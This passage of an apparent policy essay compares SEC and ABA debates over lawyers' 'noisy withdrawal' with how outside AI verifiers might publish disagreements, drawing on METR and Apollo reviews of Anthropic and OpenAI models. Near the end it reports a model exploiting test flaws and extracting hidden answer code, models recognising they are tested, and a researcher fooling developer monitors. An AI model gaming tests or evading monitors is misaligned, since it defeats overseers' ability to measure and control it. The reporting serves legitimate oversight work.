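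This argument is stronger for the phrase than for the disowned filings. A lawyer who disowns a passage in a company's annual report shows the SEC which passage to investigate, and the SEC can often infer what the lawyer knows. New York's ethics code, which Public Citizen quoted, allowed lawyers to reveal confidences "to the extent implicit in" withdrawing an opinion, which implies that withdrawing one does reveal something. Privilege is a rule of evidence that the SEC might not control, so Public Citizen wanted the SEC to reword its statement to guarantee that the notice would not breach the lawyer's duty of confidentiality under any state or federal law.

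The SEC expected few notices. It thought that the threat of one would push directors to fix the problem, and that if they did not, the notice would virtually guarantee an immediate inquiry. For paperwork purposes, it estimated that about ten people a year would make a disclosure, across roughly 18,200 companies.

### The 2003 alternative

In January 2003 the SEC adopted the up-the-ladder rule but left out noisy withdrawal. According to the SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003), more commenters opposed the withdrawal provisions than supported them, many because they feared damage to trust between lawyers and clients, and the vast majority wanted a delay. The SEC extended the comment period to April and proposed a second version alongside the first.

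In the second version, the lawyer would notify the company, which would have to make the notice public. An outside lawyer would still withdraw and cite professional considerations. An in-house lawyer would stop work on the matter and tell the company in writing that it had not responded appropriately. The company would report the notice on Form 8-K, as it does an auditor's departure, or on the equivalent forms for foreign companies.

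| | November 2002 proposal | January 2003 alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Who alerts outsiders | The lawyer | The company. If it fails to, the lawyer may inform the SEC but need not |
| Who receives the alert | The SEC | The public, through an SEC filing |
| Deadline | One business day after an outside lawyer withdraws | Two business days after the company receives the lawyer's notice |
| Content | The lawyer withdrew because of "professional considerations" | The lawyer's notice and the circumstances related to it |
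| Earlier filings | The lawyer disowns any that may be misleading | The lawyer has no duty to disown them |
| How sure the lawyer must be | Reasonably believes that a violation is continuing or about to happen | Reasonably concludes that there is substantial evidence of one |
| Past violations | The lawyer may act | Not covered |

A clear advantage of the alternative was that investors would learn of the withdrawal. The commenter Jeffrey Schultz had complained that the original notice "does little to warn investors" about events inside the company. The alternative also handled dismissals better. A lawyer who believed the company had fired them for reporting a violation would notify its chief legal officer, and the company would have to disclose that notice too.

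The alternative copied the procedure for auditors but left out a right of reply for the lawyer. If the company filed on time but gave a misleading account of the circumstances, the lawyer's permission to contact the SEC did not apply.

The SEC also asked whether a company should be exempt from disclosing a lawyer's withdrawal if a committee of independent directors, advised by a lawyer not involved in the matter, decided that the withdrawing lawyer had acted unreasonably or that the company had since fixed the problem. The exemption would have spared some companies from false alarms, but it would also have let members of the board that had failed to satisfy the lawyer decide whether investors heard about the withdrawal.

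### The supporters' arguments

Public Citizen defended the 2002 version in its comment letter, arguing that clients would lose nothing they were entitled to. State ethics rules generally required a lawyer to leave a client who persisted in fraud, and the rules in Delaware, Illinois, Maryland and some other states already allowed the lawyer to announce the departure and disown documents. Texas and Virginia let lawyers reveal much more. On this view, the SEC would only be requiring what lawyers were already allowed to do.

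The group expected that change to matter a great deal in practice, because lawyers seldom act against a paying client when they have a choice. Its main example was Enron. Texas rules would have let Enron's lawyers disclose the fraud if they had reason to know of it, but apparently none disclosed it. Enron is a single case, and the letter does not establish how much any of those lawyers knew. But OPM's law firm did know about a fraud, and it resigned without disclosing it.

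Public Citizen also argued that internal reporting fails where it is needed most, because the companies most likely to break the law are those whose senior officers are involved and whose boards are passive or under management's influence. Directors have a stronger reason to act, it said, when they know that the lawyer's next step is a notice to the SEC. If internal reporting always worked, the group added, no lawyer would need to withdraw noisily and the rule would do no harm.

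Opponents replied that the rule could do harm even if no one used it, because executives would stop confiding in their lawyers. Public Citizen thought this unlikely, arguing that dishonest officers already hide their misconduct from reputable lawyers and that companies need well-informed lawyers because securities law is so complicated. This argument is convincing about deliberate fraud, but less so about an honest executive who doesn't know whether a plan is legal and might now hesitate to ask.

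Requiring lawyers to make disclosures also had a precedent. Patent lawyers already had to reveal a client's fraud on the US Patent and Trademark Office, even if state rules would have treated the information as confidential, and the office could bar those who did not. Public Citizen saw a close parallel with the SEC, since both agencies depend on what applicants or companies tell them.

Many law professors took the same side. *Comments of Susan P. Koniak, Roger C. Cramton and George M. Cohen* (2002) was written by specialists in lawyers' duties when clients commit fraud, and had a list attached of academics who broadly agreed. The SEC cited the three among the commenters who thought the up-the-ladder rule needed noisy withdrawal to be effective, because noisy withdrawal dealt with companies that refused to correct a violation. Another commenter, William Simon, thought much heavier reporting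 duties would be compatible with companies' legitimate interest in confidentiality.

Supporters of the original proposal liked the alternative much less. Public Citizen objected that it relied on disclosure by a client that had already refused to fix the problem, and that it dropped the lawyer's duty to disown misleading filings. Eliot Cohen (2003), an investor, found it "unfathomable" that such companies would disclose the problem promptly and accurately. The alternative would have let the lawyer inform the SEC if the company stayed silent, which answers part of this objection but does not help if the company files something misleading.

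Public Citizen proposed several changes to the 2002 text, two of which would matter to an AI verifier. The first was to state explicitly that the duty to disown documents continues after the lawyer is dismissed, since otherwise a client could prevent a noisy withdrawal by firing the lawyer first. A developer could likewise end a verifier's contract as soon as it sensed trouble. The second was a safe harbour, which would protect anyone who sends the notice in good faith against lawsuits. A small evaluator facing a developer's legal department would need this at least as much as a law firm would.

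### What became of the proposals

The SEC adopted neither version. Section 307 had set a 180-day deadline, but commenters pointed out that the deadline applied only to the up-the-ladder rule. Once the SEC had issued that rule, it did not have to decide about noisy withdrawal.

Nineteen years later, Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, called section 307 an "unfulfilled mandate" and urged the agency to revisit it. *“Minimum Standards” for Lawyers Practicing Before the SEC* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022) reported her remarks and added that the SEC had never brought a case for breach of the up-the-ladder rule it did adopt.

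As of 2026, the SEC does not seem to have adopted or withdrawn either version, so both formally remain proposals. In June 2025, its *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions* withdrew 14 unfinished proposals with file numbers dating from 2010 to 2023. The noisy-withdrawal file, which dates from 2002, was not among them.

As a result, nobody knows whether the compulsory version would have produced the estimated ten disclosures a year, or whether a notice would have led to an inquiry, as the SEC was confident it would.

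### A recipient who knows the code, and few other reasons to use it

The SEC would have recognized "professional considerations" as a warning, because it had written the phrase into its proposed rule, and it had the power to investigate. An ordinary investor who read that a law firm had left for that reason might well have taken the term for a polite formula and missed the warning.

US bankruptcy courts are an example of a recipient that understands what a lawyer's withdrawal can signal. The American Bankruptcy Institute article advises lawyers for bankrupt companies who discover fraud to ask the court's permission to withdraw, to state that ethics rules make it impossible to continue, and, if necessary, to disown any court papers affected by the fraud. A judge who reads such a request can appoint a trustee or examiner, who can waive the company's privilege and question the lawyer directly.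 The article also predicts that a well-drafted request will prompt creditors to demand an examination of the company. But if the company's president is at the airport, about to leave with $1 million of its cash, only immediate and direct disclosure is enough.

The signal also has to be hard to mistake for an ordinary departure. Lawyers leave clients over fees, workload and personality, and OPM exploited this when it blamed its old firm's fees and size for the split. The 2002 proposal addressed the problem mainly by limiting when a notice was required, rather than by its wording. A lawyer who left over an unpaid bill would send the SEC nothing, so the arrival of a notice would itself be informative. But the notice would have had the same wording whether the violation was continuing or long finished.

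AI verifiers can have many innocent reasons to stop work, such as a lack of staff or money, or a release date that comes too soon. A regulator would learn very little from a notice that could refer to any of these. A rule for AI would therefore need a short list of triggers, but the lawyers' list does not fit. In the missing-logs case, for example, the verifier knows of no violation, only that the developer refused to hand over a week of records.

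A developer's refusal to provide evidence could be a separate trigger for notifying the regulator. But if verifiers used the same phrase for a refusal and for proof that a claim is false, the regulator might treat every refusal as fraud or, after a few harmless ones, ignore the notices altogether. Using separate phrases, such as "the evidence contradicts the claim" and "the developer withheld evidence", would reveal slightly more but prevent most of the confusion. If a notice said that the developer withheld evidence, a regulator with the power to demand records could ask the developer for the missing week of logs, and the verifier would not have to say anything about their contents.

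## Objecting in private: the case for confidentiality

A verifier can resign publicly or alert a regulator only because the client gave it access. Opponents of both methods argue that if verifiers use them, clients will stop giving any verifier access. They want the verifier to take its objection to the client's managers, then to the board, and tell nobody else.

They first argue that people are candid with a verifier only if they trust that what they say won't be used against them. In the missing-logs case, the verifier might first hear about the missing week from an engineer who mentions it in passing. An engineer who expects the remark to appear in a public notice will refer the verifier to the legal department instead, and the verifier will learn less than it would have under a promise of silence. Confidentiality also affects whether developers hire verifiers at all. A developer that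 sees a rival embarrassed by the rival's own verifier may decide that it is safer not to have one, which would leave it with no outside checks.

On this view, private objections also get more done. The verifier keeps its access and can explain to the directors why one week of records matters. The directors can order the logs handed over without admitting anything in public. If the verifier has misunderstood the records, a private objection wastes only a meeting, but a public one could do serious damage. Super Micro lost a third of its market value in a day when its auditor's letter became public.

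### The bar association's letters and the replies

The most developed version of this case comes from the debate over noisy withdrawal. American Bar Association (2002) set out the association's objections in a letter to the SEC on 18 December 2002. American Bar Association (2003) added to them the following April, after the SEC had proposed that companies announce their lawyers' withdrawals. The association agreed that a lawyer who finds a serious violation may have to report it to the board. In a later letter, New York City Bar Association (2023) recalled that its comments of December 2002 had also supported up-the-ladder reporting while opposing noisy withdrawal. The dispute was about what a lawyer should do after the board has heard the objection and done nothing.

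The law professors who had backed noisy withdrawal argued the other side in two letters. Their first letter is dated one day before the association's, so they were answering arguments already in circulation. Koniak, Cramton and Cohen (2003) returned to those arguments in April.

The association worried most about close calls. Securities lawyers often have to judge unclear questions, such as whether bad news is important enough that the company must publish it. If a company knew its lawyer might have to alert the SEC over such a disagreement, it might not consult a qualified lawyer, or might withhold awkward facts. The lawyer would also have a personal stake in the answer, because wrongly staying silent could bring an SEC penalty and wrongly alerting the SEC could bring a lawsuit from the client.

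Koniak and colleagues called such worries "rhetoric without substance", because confidentiality already had so many exceptions. A company's secrets belong to the company, not to the managers who confide them, so new managers or a bankruptcy trustee can disclose them. Lawyers can reveal confidences to collect a fee or defend themselves, and the attorney-client privilege does not cover conversations that further a crime or fraud. Managers talk to lawyers anyway, because companies need legal advice. This reply shows that executives can live without absolute secrecy, but it is a weaker defense of compulsory notice. Bankruptcy or a fee dispute seems remote to an executive deciding what to say, whereas the SEC's notice would have gone out within one business day of the lawyer's withdrawal.

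The association also argued that even a notice containing no facts would do much the same damage as revealing a confidence, because it would promptly bring an investigation and perhaps lawsuits. It doubted that the SEC could protect the client's privilege in those lawsuits. Some courts let a company show privileged documents to the SEC and still withhold them from everyone else, but others had refused. The SEC had relied on the dissenting opinion in one of the cases where the court refused. The professors largely agreed with the association on this point. In their first letter, Koniak and colleagues wrote that the SEC had no authority to change the rules of evidence that courts apply. They added in April that the privilege protects only what lawyer and client said to each other, so a company cannot refuse to answer questions about a transaction merely because it once discussed it with its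 lawyer.

This part of the debate matters least for AI, because a verifier has no comparable privilege to lose. Its duty of confidentiality comes from a contract, and the parties can write exceptions into that contract before the work starts.

A third concern was that lawyers would leave too early. The duty to notify the SEC began when a board failed to respond properly, so a cautious lawyer would withdraw before then, just when the client most needed advice. Even a lawyer who stayed would lose the time to persuade the client. The board might be acting in good faith, and further talks with outside experts might show that the lawyer was wrong, but by then the notice would have hurt shareholders needlessly.

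The professors answered that lawyers would rarely have to send the notice, because they found it hard to imagine a board that would choose a noisy withdrawal over obeying the law. They wrote that a lawyer who leaves silently protects no investor, since the company can continue the fraud until the next lawyer leaves silently too. OPM Leasing had done almost exactly this. But they did not really answer the prediction about early exits, which applies with some force to AI. If a developer's refusal to hand over records triggered a public notice, a timid verifier could avoid having to send one by never asking for the records.

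The association's April letter also argued that once an objection had reached independent directors, they should decide whether to publish. Under the alternative proposal, a lawyer could force the company to make a public announcement simply by leaving, even if the lawyer's judgement was debatable or wrong. The association added that the alternative could do the company more harm than the original proposal, because the company's announcement would become public almost at once, whereas a notice to the SEC would not. If the SEC insisted on the alternative, the association wanted the company to have a chance to persuade the SEC in private first.

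The professors thought the company's announcement was an adequate substitute, and better in one respect because the company would have to describe the circumstances of the withdrawal. They answered the claim that opponents were defending clients by saying that the client is the company, not its managers and directors, and that the company's shareholders were not complaining about the rule.

The case for confidentiality is weaker for AI verifiers than for lawyers. A company hires a lawyer for its own benefit, so secrecy serves the purpose of the relationship. A verifier's conclusion is meant for users, insurers and governments, who cannot see the evidence. A verifier that reports only to the developer's board does useful work, but as a consultant, and directors owe their duties to the company rather than to the people its model might harm.

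### The ladder the SEC built

The SEC adopted the part of its proposal that both sides could accept. Part 205 of its regulations took effect in August 2003. SEC (2012) sets out the duty as a series of steps for any lawyer who represents a listed company before the agency.

1. A lawyer who becomes aware of evidence of a material violation reports it at once to the company's chief legal officer, or to both the chief legal officer and the chief executive.
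2. The chief legal officer looks into it. An officer who concludes that there is no violation must tell the lawyer so and explain why. Otherwise the officer must take all reasonable steps to get the company to respond appropriately, and must tell the lawyer what happened.
3. If the lawyer does not reasonably believe that an appropriate response has come within a reasonable time, the lawyer reports to the board's audit committee. A company without one must have another committee of independent directors hear the report, or else the whole board. A lawyer who reasonably believes that the first step would be futile can start here.
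4. If the response is still inadequate, the lawyer explains why to the officers and directors who received the reports.

The duty to report goes no further. A lawyer who believes the company fired them for reporting may tell the board, but does not have to.

Only credible evidence sets the process going. In the release that accompanied the rule, the SEC explained that a violation must be more than a mere possibility but need not be more likely than not, and that lawyers do not have to report gossip or hearsay. The rule itself, more awkwardly, requires a lawyer to report if it would be "unreasonable" for a competent lawyer "not to conclude" that a violation is reasonably likely. Koniak and her colleagues objected that any decent lawyer could find a reading of the evidence that made doing nothing "not unreasonable", and that the SEC would have to prove two negatives to enforce the rule.

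A lawyer who gets an *appropriate response* can stop pursuing the matter, and there are three kinds. The company can satisfy the lawyer that no violation has happened or is about to. It can fix the problem. Or, with the consent of the board or a suitable committee, it can have another lawyer review the evidence, and then either carry out most of that lawyer's recommendations or receive advice that it has a "colourable" defence, meaning one that a lawyer may properly argue even if it might lose.

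As under the 2002 proposal, a bare assurance from the company is not enough. The professors thought the third kind of response demanded almost as little of companies. Koniak and colleagues wrote that colourable defences "are a dime a dozen", and that having an argument ready for court is no reason to let a company continue conduct that is probably illegal. The SEC wanted lawyers to be free to defend clients in disputes with the agency, but the rule does not require such a dispute.

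The final rule kept the proposal's special committee of independent directors, and a lawyer who reports to the committee has no further duty. But the rule weakened the committee's own obligation. The proposal would have made each member responsible for notifying the SEC if the company ignored the committee's recommendations. Under the final rule, the committee acts by majority vote and may notify the SEC in that case.

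Concern for candour also helped defeat an SEC proposal to require lawyers to document their reports and the answers they received. Commenters opposed the requirement almost unanimously, some because managers would be less honest with a lawyer who was building a file, and the SEC dropped it. In proposing it, the SEC had cited a lawyer who wrote down his reasons for resigning from his firm over inadequate disclosures. When investors later sued, the court dismissed him from the case because his notes showed that he had taken no part in the fraud. A verifier that objects only in private has even more reason to keep such notes, since there will be no public record of its objection if the claim later proves false.

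Suppose a contract gave an AI verifier a similar ladder. A verifier that was refused logs would write to the developer's head of security, who would have to investigate the refusal and give reasons. If the reasons were weak, the verifier would write to a committee of independent directors. The directors might release the logs, or let a specialist read them under stricter conditions and tell the verifier whether any session was missing from the monitoring records. They might also get advice that the refusal was defensible, which would meet Part 205's definition of an appropriate response.

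Directors who had read the verifier's objection could not later claim that nobody told them. But users and regulators would know nothing of the dispute, and the developer could go on telling them that its monitoring covered everything.

### Permission to go outside

Part 205 does give lawyers one way to raise a concern outside the company. A lawyer may disclose confidential information to the SEC without the client's consent, as Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Implementing Section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* noted, but has no duty to do so. In August 2003 the ABA moved its model rules in the same direction by amending Rule 1.13, on clients that are organisations, and Rule 1.6, on confidentiality. State courts decide whether to adopt such changes.

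Before then, Rule 1.13 treated reporting to the highest authority as one of several steps a lawyer might choose, and Rule 1.6 did not let lawyers reveal a client's secrets to prevent a purely financial fraud. GlobalCapital's *Derivatives, Issuers & Counsel* described the SEC's rule on reporting up the ladder as similar to the ABA's new rule on organisations. The rules on reporting outside the organisation differ in whom they protect.

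| Rule | Inside the client | Outside the client |
|---|---|---|
| SEC, Part 205 | The lawyer must report credible evidence of a material violation, up to the board if necessary | The lawyer may tell the SEC, mainly to prevent or repair a violation that does investors or the company substantial financial harm |
| ABA Rule 1.13 | A lawyer who knows of a violation likely to injure the organisation substantially must refer it upwards, unless the lawyer reasonably believes that this is not in the organisation's best interest | If the highest authority fails to deal with a clear violation, the lawyer may reveal what is necessary to prevent substantial injury to the organisation |
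| ABA Rule 1.6 | No duty to report upwards | The lawyer may reveal what is necessary to prevent or repair a crime or fraud that does others substantial financial harm, if the client used the lawyer's services for it |

The ABA had explained in its April letter why it could accept permission but not a duty. A client knows that a lawyer with a choice will use professional judgement, whereas a lawyer under a federal order has to worry about violating that order. The client is therefore more likely to include the lawyer with a choice in difficult decisions, which gives that lawyer a better chance to talk the client out of breaking the law.

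Supporters of a duty drew the opposite conclusion, since Enron's lawyers had been free to speak and apparently had not. A small AI evaluator would probably be even more reluctant to speak. It would have to decide in each case whether to offend a company that controls its access to the next model, and it could not tell the company that the rules required it to speak.

### What an AI developer has to protect

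AI developers have reasons for secrecy that lawyers' clients often lack, and the limits they place on embedded evaluators already reflect some of them.

Trade secrets are the most familiar reason for confidentiality. The law protects them only while the owner takes reasonable care to keep them secret, and a company cannot take a secret back once a rival has read it. Usage logs can reveal unannounced products, the methods a research team is trying and how much computing power it has. Even a careful summary can leak some of this. If a verifier names the week whose logs the developer refused to share, a well-informed competitor may be able to guess what the developer was working on.

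Security is a better reason for silence, at least for a time. If a verifier finds that the monitoring system does not record a certain kind of session, a thief or a dishonest employee could use that gap. Publishing it before the developer has closed it would be reckless. Security researchers have long dealt with the same problem in ordinary software by telling the manufacturer first and publishing after it has had time to fix the flaw. Their practice supports a delay, but it does not give the developer a right to permanent silence.

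Developers may also worry about where a verifier's staff will work next. Few people can evaluate frontier models, the same organisations work for several competing developers, and an evaluator who has spent months at one company may later take a job at another. Even if a contract forbids them to disclose what they learned, they will still remember it. This is a reason to limit what a verifier's staff see, or to make them wait before joining a competitor, but it has little to do with whether the verifier may say that it could not confirm a claim.

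The developers' best argument for private objections may be that evaluators are new to this work. Unlike auditors, they have no detailed standards or long record of disputes to learn from, and they may be looking at a developer's internal systems for the first time. They will sometimes mistake an oddity in the records for a breach, and the quickest way to find out is to talk to the engineers who built the system. But new evaluators are also easier to talk out of a correct conclusion, especially by people who know the system far better and control the evidence.

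All four reasons favour keeping evidence confidential and giving the developer a chance to correct mistakes before anyone publishes. They give little support to hiding the fact that a verifier could not confirm a claim the developer has already made in public. To justify hiding that, a developer has to rely on deterrence, arguing that developers will stop inviting verifiers who can publish even this much.

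### Whether fear of exposure keeps clients away

Researchers could test the deterrence argument by checking whether clients who face a disclosure rule tell their advisers less than other clients do, and hire fewer advisers. American states provide a rough experiment, because their ethics rules for lawyers differ. In December 2002, Koniak and colleagues counted forty states that allowed lawyers to disclose confidential information to prevent or repair a client's criminal fraud. Four of these, including Florida, New Jersey and Virginia, required disclosure.

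The professors wrote in their April letter that there was no evidence that corporate clients in these states avoided lawyers or told them less, or that the quality of legal work or compliance had fallen. This is a fair challenge to people who predict serious harm, but an absence of evidence means little unless someone has looked for it, and the letter cited no survey or comparison. The ABA argued from likely effects and offered no measurements either. Neither side had shown that it was right, because neither had directly compared what clients told their lawyers under different rules.

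Earlier history gives the professors some support. The ABA's model code of 1969 required lawyers to disclose a client's fraud committed using their services, and the professors wrote that this was the law in almost every state until 1974. The ABA then added an exception for privileged information, and a year later its ethics committee interpreted the exception to cover all confidential information. The professors attributed the change to a lawsuit in which the SEC's enforcement staff had argued that lawyers must do what the code required. Only 14 of the more than forty states that had adopted the original wording followed the ABA. So companies kept hiring lawyers for years under a rule much harsher than noisy withdrawal.

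But clients may never have expected anyone to apply the duty. By the professors' own account, the ABA was comfortable with it only as long as no one in authority enforced it. Florida is on their list of states that required disclosure, yet in 2002 its bar's governors refused to let a dismissed corporate lawyer take his concerns to the SEC. The American record shows that companies will tolerate a disclosure rule on paper, but not how they would behave if their lawyers routinely followed one.

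Company auditing is a harder test of the prediction that clients won't hire verifiers who may contradict them, because departing auditors do contradict clients publicly, as Ernst & Young did. Listed companies still hire auditors, but they are required to. The professors' main reply to the ABA has the same limit. They argued that companies confide in lawyers because they need legal advice. But nothing forces an AI developer to use a verifier. Deterrence is therefore a more serious worry in AI than it was in law. A legal requirement to have claims checked would force developers to hire a verifier, but it would not make their engineers more willing to talk.

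Developers' conduct so far suggests that they tolerate some exposure. OpenAI named METR as an embedded assessor in November 2026, less than three months after METR published an investigation into how OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic has also widened METR's access. But developers were under heavy public and political pressure to accept outside checks, and many of them could still review what evaluators wrote. Their conduct is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat a verifier that could publish an objection without their approval.

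The candour argument also depends on employees keeping quiet because they fear what the verifier will do with their words. They may be more afraid of their employer. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees. Two of them link their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. If the two are right, a verifier's promise to the company to stay silent would not have protected them. If OpenAI is right, the dismissals are not evidence of how it treats staff who help evaluators. Employees elsewhere cannot easily tell which account is true, and some will probably be more careful either way. A developer that wants candid staff could promise in writing not to punish them for answering a verifier's questions, and could keep that promise whether or not the verifier was free to publish.

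## Staying and publishing the disagreement: the practice of AI evaluators

If a verifier objects only in private, the public is left relying on a claim the verifier could not confirm. Since late 2025, AI evaluators have tried staying in the engagement and publishing a report on where they disagree with the developer or what they could not establish.

A verifier that stays and publishes its disagreement can describe the problem far more exactly than one that resigns. Ernst & Young's resignation left Super Micro's investors guessing how serious the problem was. In the missing-logs case, a verifier that stayed could write that the two sets of records matched for 92% of the quarter, that the developer declined to hand over the usage logs for the remaining week, and that the verifier knew of no unmonitored use in that week but could not rule it out. Readers would know what was in dispute, why,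 and how much it mattered. The report would also be fairer to the developer than a resignation, which people could take as an accusation.

A verifier that stays also keeps its access and can object more often. It can publish small disagreements in every report, but it can resign only once and will probably save that for something serious.

A verifier that stays and publishes its disagreement usually needs the developer's permission to publish, and if it hopes to be invited back, it has a reason to soften its criticism. Its continued presence may also reassure people who never read its objections. How much these drawbacks matter depends on what evaluators have managed to publish.

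### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR published reviews of three of these reports between October 2025 and May 2026, each after seeing non-public material.

METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read redacted and unredacted drafts, obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation, and agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal, though METR thought this unlikely. Both the report and the review went through several revisions.

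METR (2026) published its second review on 12 March, about five weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had sent METR an unredacted sabotage report and a draft of an internal review, and had answered more than two dozen questions. The full document, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), grades each disagreement as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue casts real doubt on a claim but leaves the key conclusion standing. A critical issue would probably change the key conclusion, and METR found none. The missing week of logs would probably count as critical, because one unmonitored session would make the developer's claim false.

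METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it disagreed on two major points about the evidence. One was *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, that is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. The other was the limits of the model's abilities, for which Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

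Several findings in the review came from continued conversation with Anthropic, which a verifier that had left would not have had. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains a model, that reward seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments. This gap resembles the missing week of logs, except that Anthropic disclosed it and had people check that the unscanned environments looked no more worrying than the rest. METR first rated its concerns about the scan significant, then lowered them to minor after seeing this and other results. It also published the 4% figure.

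Anthropic also told METR that one of its experiments had methodological problems. The experiment tested whether the model could carry out a hidden task without attracting a monitor's attention, and Anthropic thought the results probably overstated the model's skill. METR published this criticism too, adding that it now thought other experiments in the report were slightly more likely to have undetected problems.

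METR also assessed whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable, which gave readers an outside opinion on passages they could not see. Anthropic had cut five passages from the public version, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR agreed that publishing them would have downsides for Anthropic without significantly improving public understanding. But it noted that one of the four contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive, and that Anthropic could release part of one passage with little downside.

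Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's draft. METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its review, published reviews of both versions, and advised readers to use the earlier one. If it had published only the later review, outsiders would not have learned of the problems the revision addressed.

### The survey of sixteen employees

The disagreement was sharper in the third review, on 8 May 2026. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) replied, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

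Much of the dispute concerned the same staff survey, in which Anthropic had asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR pointed out that the lowest probability a respondent could choose was "Unlikely", defined as anything under 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% and one who thought it was zero would have given the same answer, yet Anthropic was using the survey to show that the risk was very low. METR also thought the wording might nudge people towards low answers, since the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

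Five of the 16 survey participants at first gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them individually and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In its March review, METR accepted that all five had changed their minds. By May it had learned from Anthropic that one of them had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". METR called the published summary inaccurate and suggested that Anthropic report 15 answers below 50% and one person who did not directly answer. METR found this error when it reviewed the survey a second time, which it could do only because it was still working with Anthropic.

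METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied instead on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of research. Auditing rules would have hidden this disagreement, because an auditor who finds enough evidence elsewhere can give a clean opinion, and shareholders may never learn that the company's own records were inadequate. METR rated its agreement with the conclusion separately from the quality of the argument, so readers could see both.

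Some of the evidence that reassured METR did not exist when Anthropic released the model. METR wrote that if it had to rely on the original report alone, it would likely disagree with the conclusion. It started work on 6 March and published nine weeks later, when Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, that the review did not cover. A dissent published three months after release can improve the next report, but it comes too late to affect the decision to release.

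METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the missing answer and another small misstatement about the survey, so it dropped both points from an updated version of the review. It kept its more basic objections, for example that Anthropic had not argued for its assumption that AI research is the first field where dangerous automation would show up, and had not considered that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it.

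METR and Anthropic kept working together after the disagreement. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, done in partnership with Anthropic. But risk reports do not automatically get an outside review. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern Anthropic, had the power to request an external review of the August 2026 report but had not used it.

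### One report on four developers

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 applied one set of questions to four developers, whereas a review of a single company's argument depends on that company having written one. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's announcement, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written-out reasoning and review non-public evidence. The report examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could deliberately cause harm and presented six key findings about the agents' means, motive and opportunity.

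METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which a METR researcher acted in place of an AI model and tried to get past a developer's monitors. The researcher disabled or fooled them with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find this very hard. A verifier that had resigned over the quality of the monitoring could not have run the exercise.

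METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then had a right of approval over non-public evidence. This combines private objection with publication, since each company sees the details first and can correct mistakes before the public gets a version. A joint report may also be easier for a developer to accept because it doesn't single out the one company that let evaluators in. However, the four companies control much of the evidence readers would need to judge the findings.

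### Declining to reach a conclusion

A verifier may also stay and report that it cannot tell whether a claim is true. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did this with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave it an early version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. The model's system card, a public document describing the developer's tests of a new model, includes a statement of the result that Apollo co-wrote and endorsed.

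In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment. But the model often remarked that it was in a test, so Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Developing these would have taken significant time, so Apollo gave no formal assessment. Its testing should therefore not be treated as "evidence for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6". Anthropic acknowledged that the work "did not yield conclusive results", said it was still interested in testing with Apollo and others, and released the model.

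An auditor would call this a disclaimer of opinion. It is better than a favourable summary with a caveat, because Apollo prevented anyone from citing the fact that it had reported no bad findings as reassurance. METR's March review gave similar reasons for doubting Anthropic's own alignment tests, which suggests that Apollo had identified a real problem.

Apollo's statement does not make clear whether the obstacle was the model or the schedule. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, took it to mean that Apollo did not have enough time, and worried that Anthropic was interested in outside testing only if it took about three days. Anthropic published the card on 5 February, 12 days after Apollo first got access. If Apollo asked for more time and Anthropic refused, an auditor would treat that as a restriction imposed by the client. Anthropic was not to blame if nobody yet knew how to test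 such a model. Apollo could have settled the matter by saying whether it had asked for an extension.

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a narrower example. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without its guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning. METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had measured with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

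| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

METR published all three estimates and wrote that it did not consider any of them "a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities". It could have published only the first, which came from its standard method and looked unremarkable, so publishing the others was candid.

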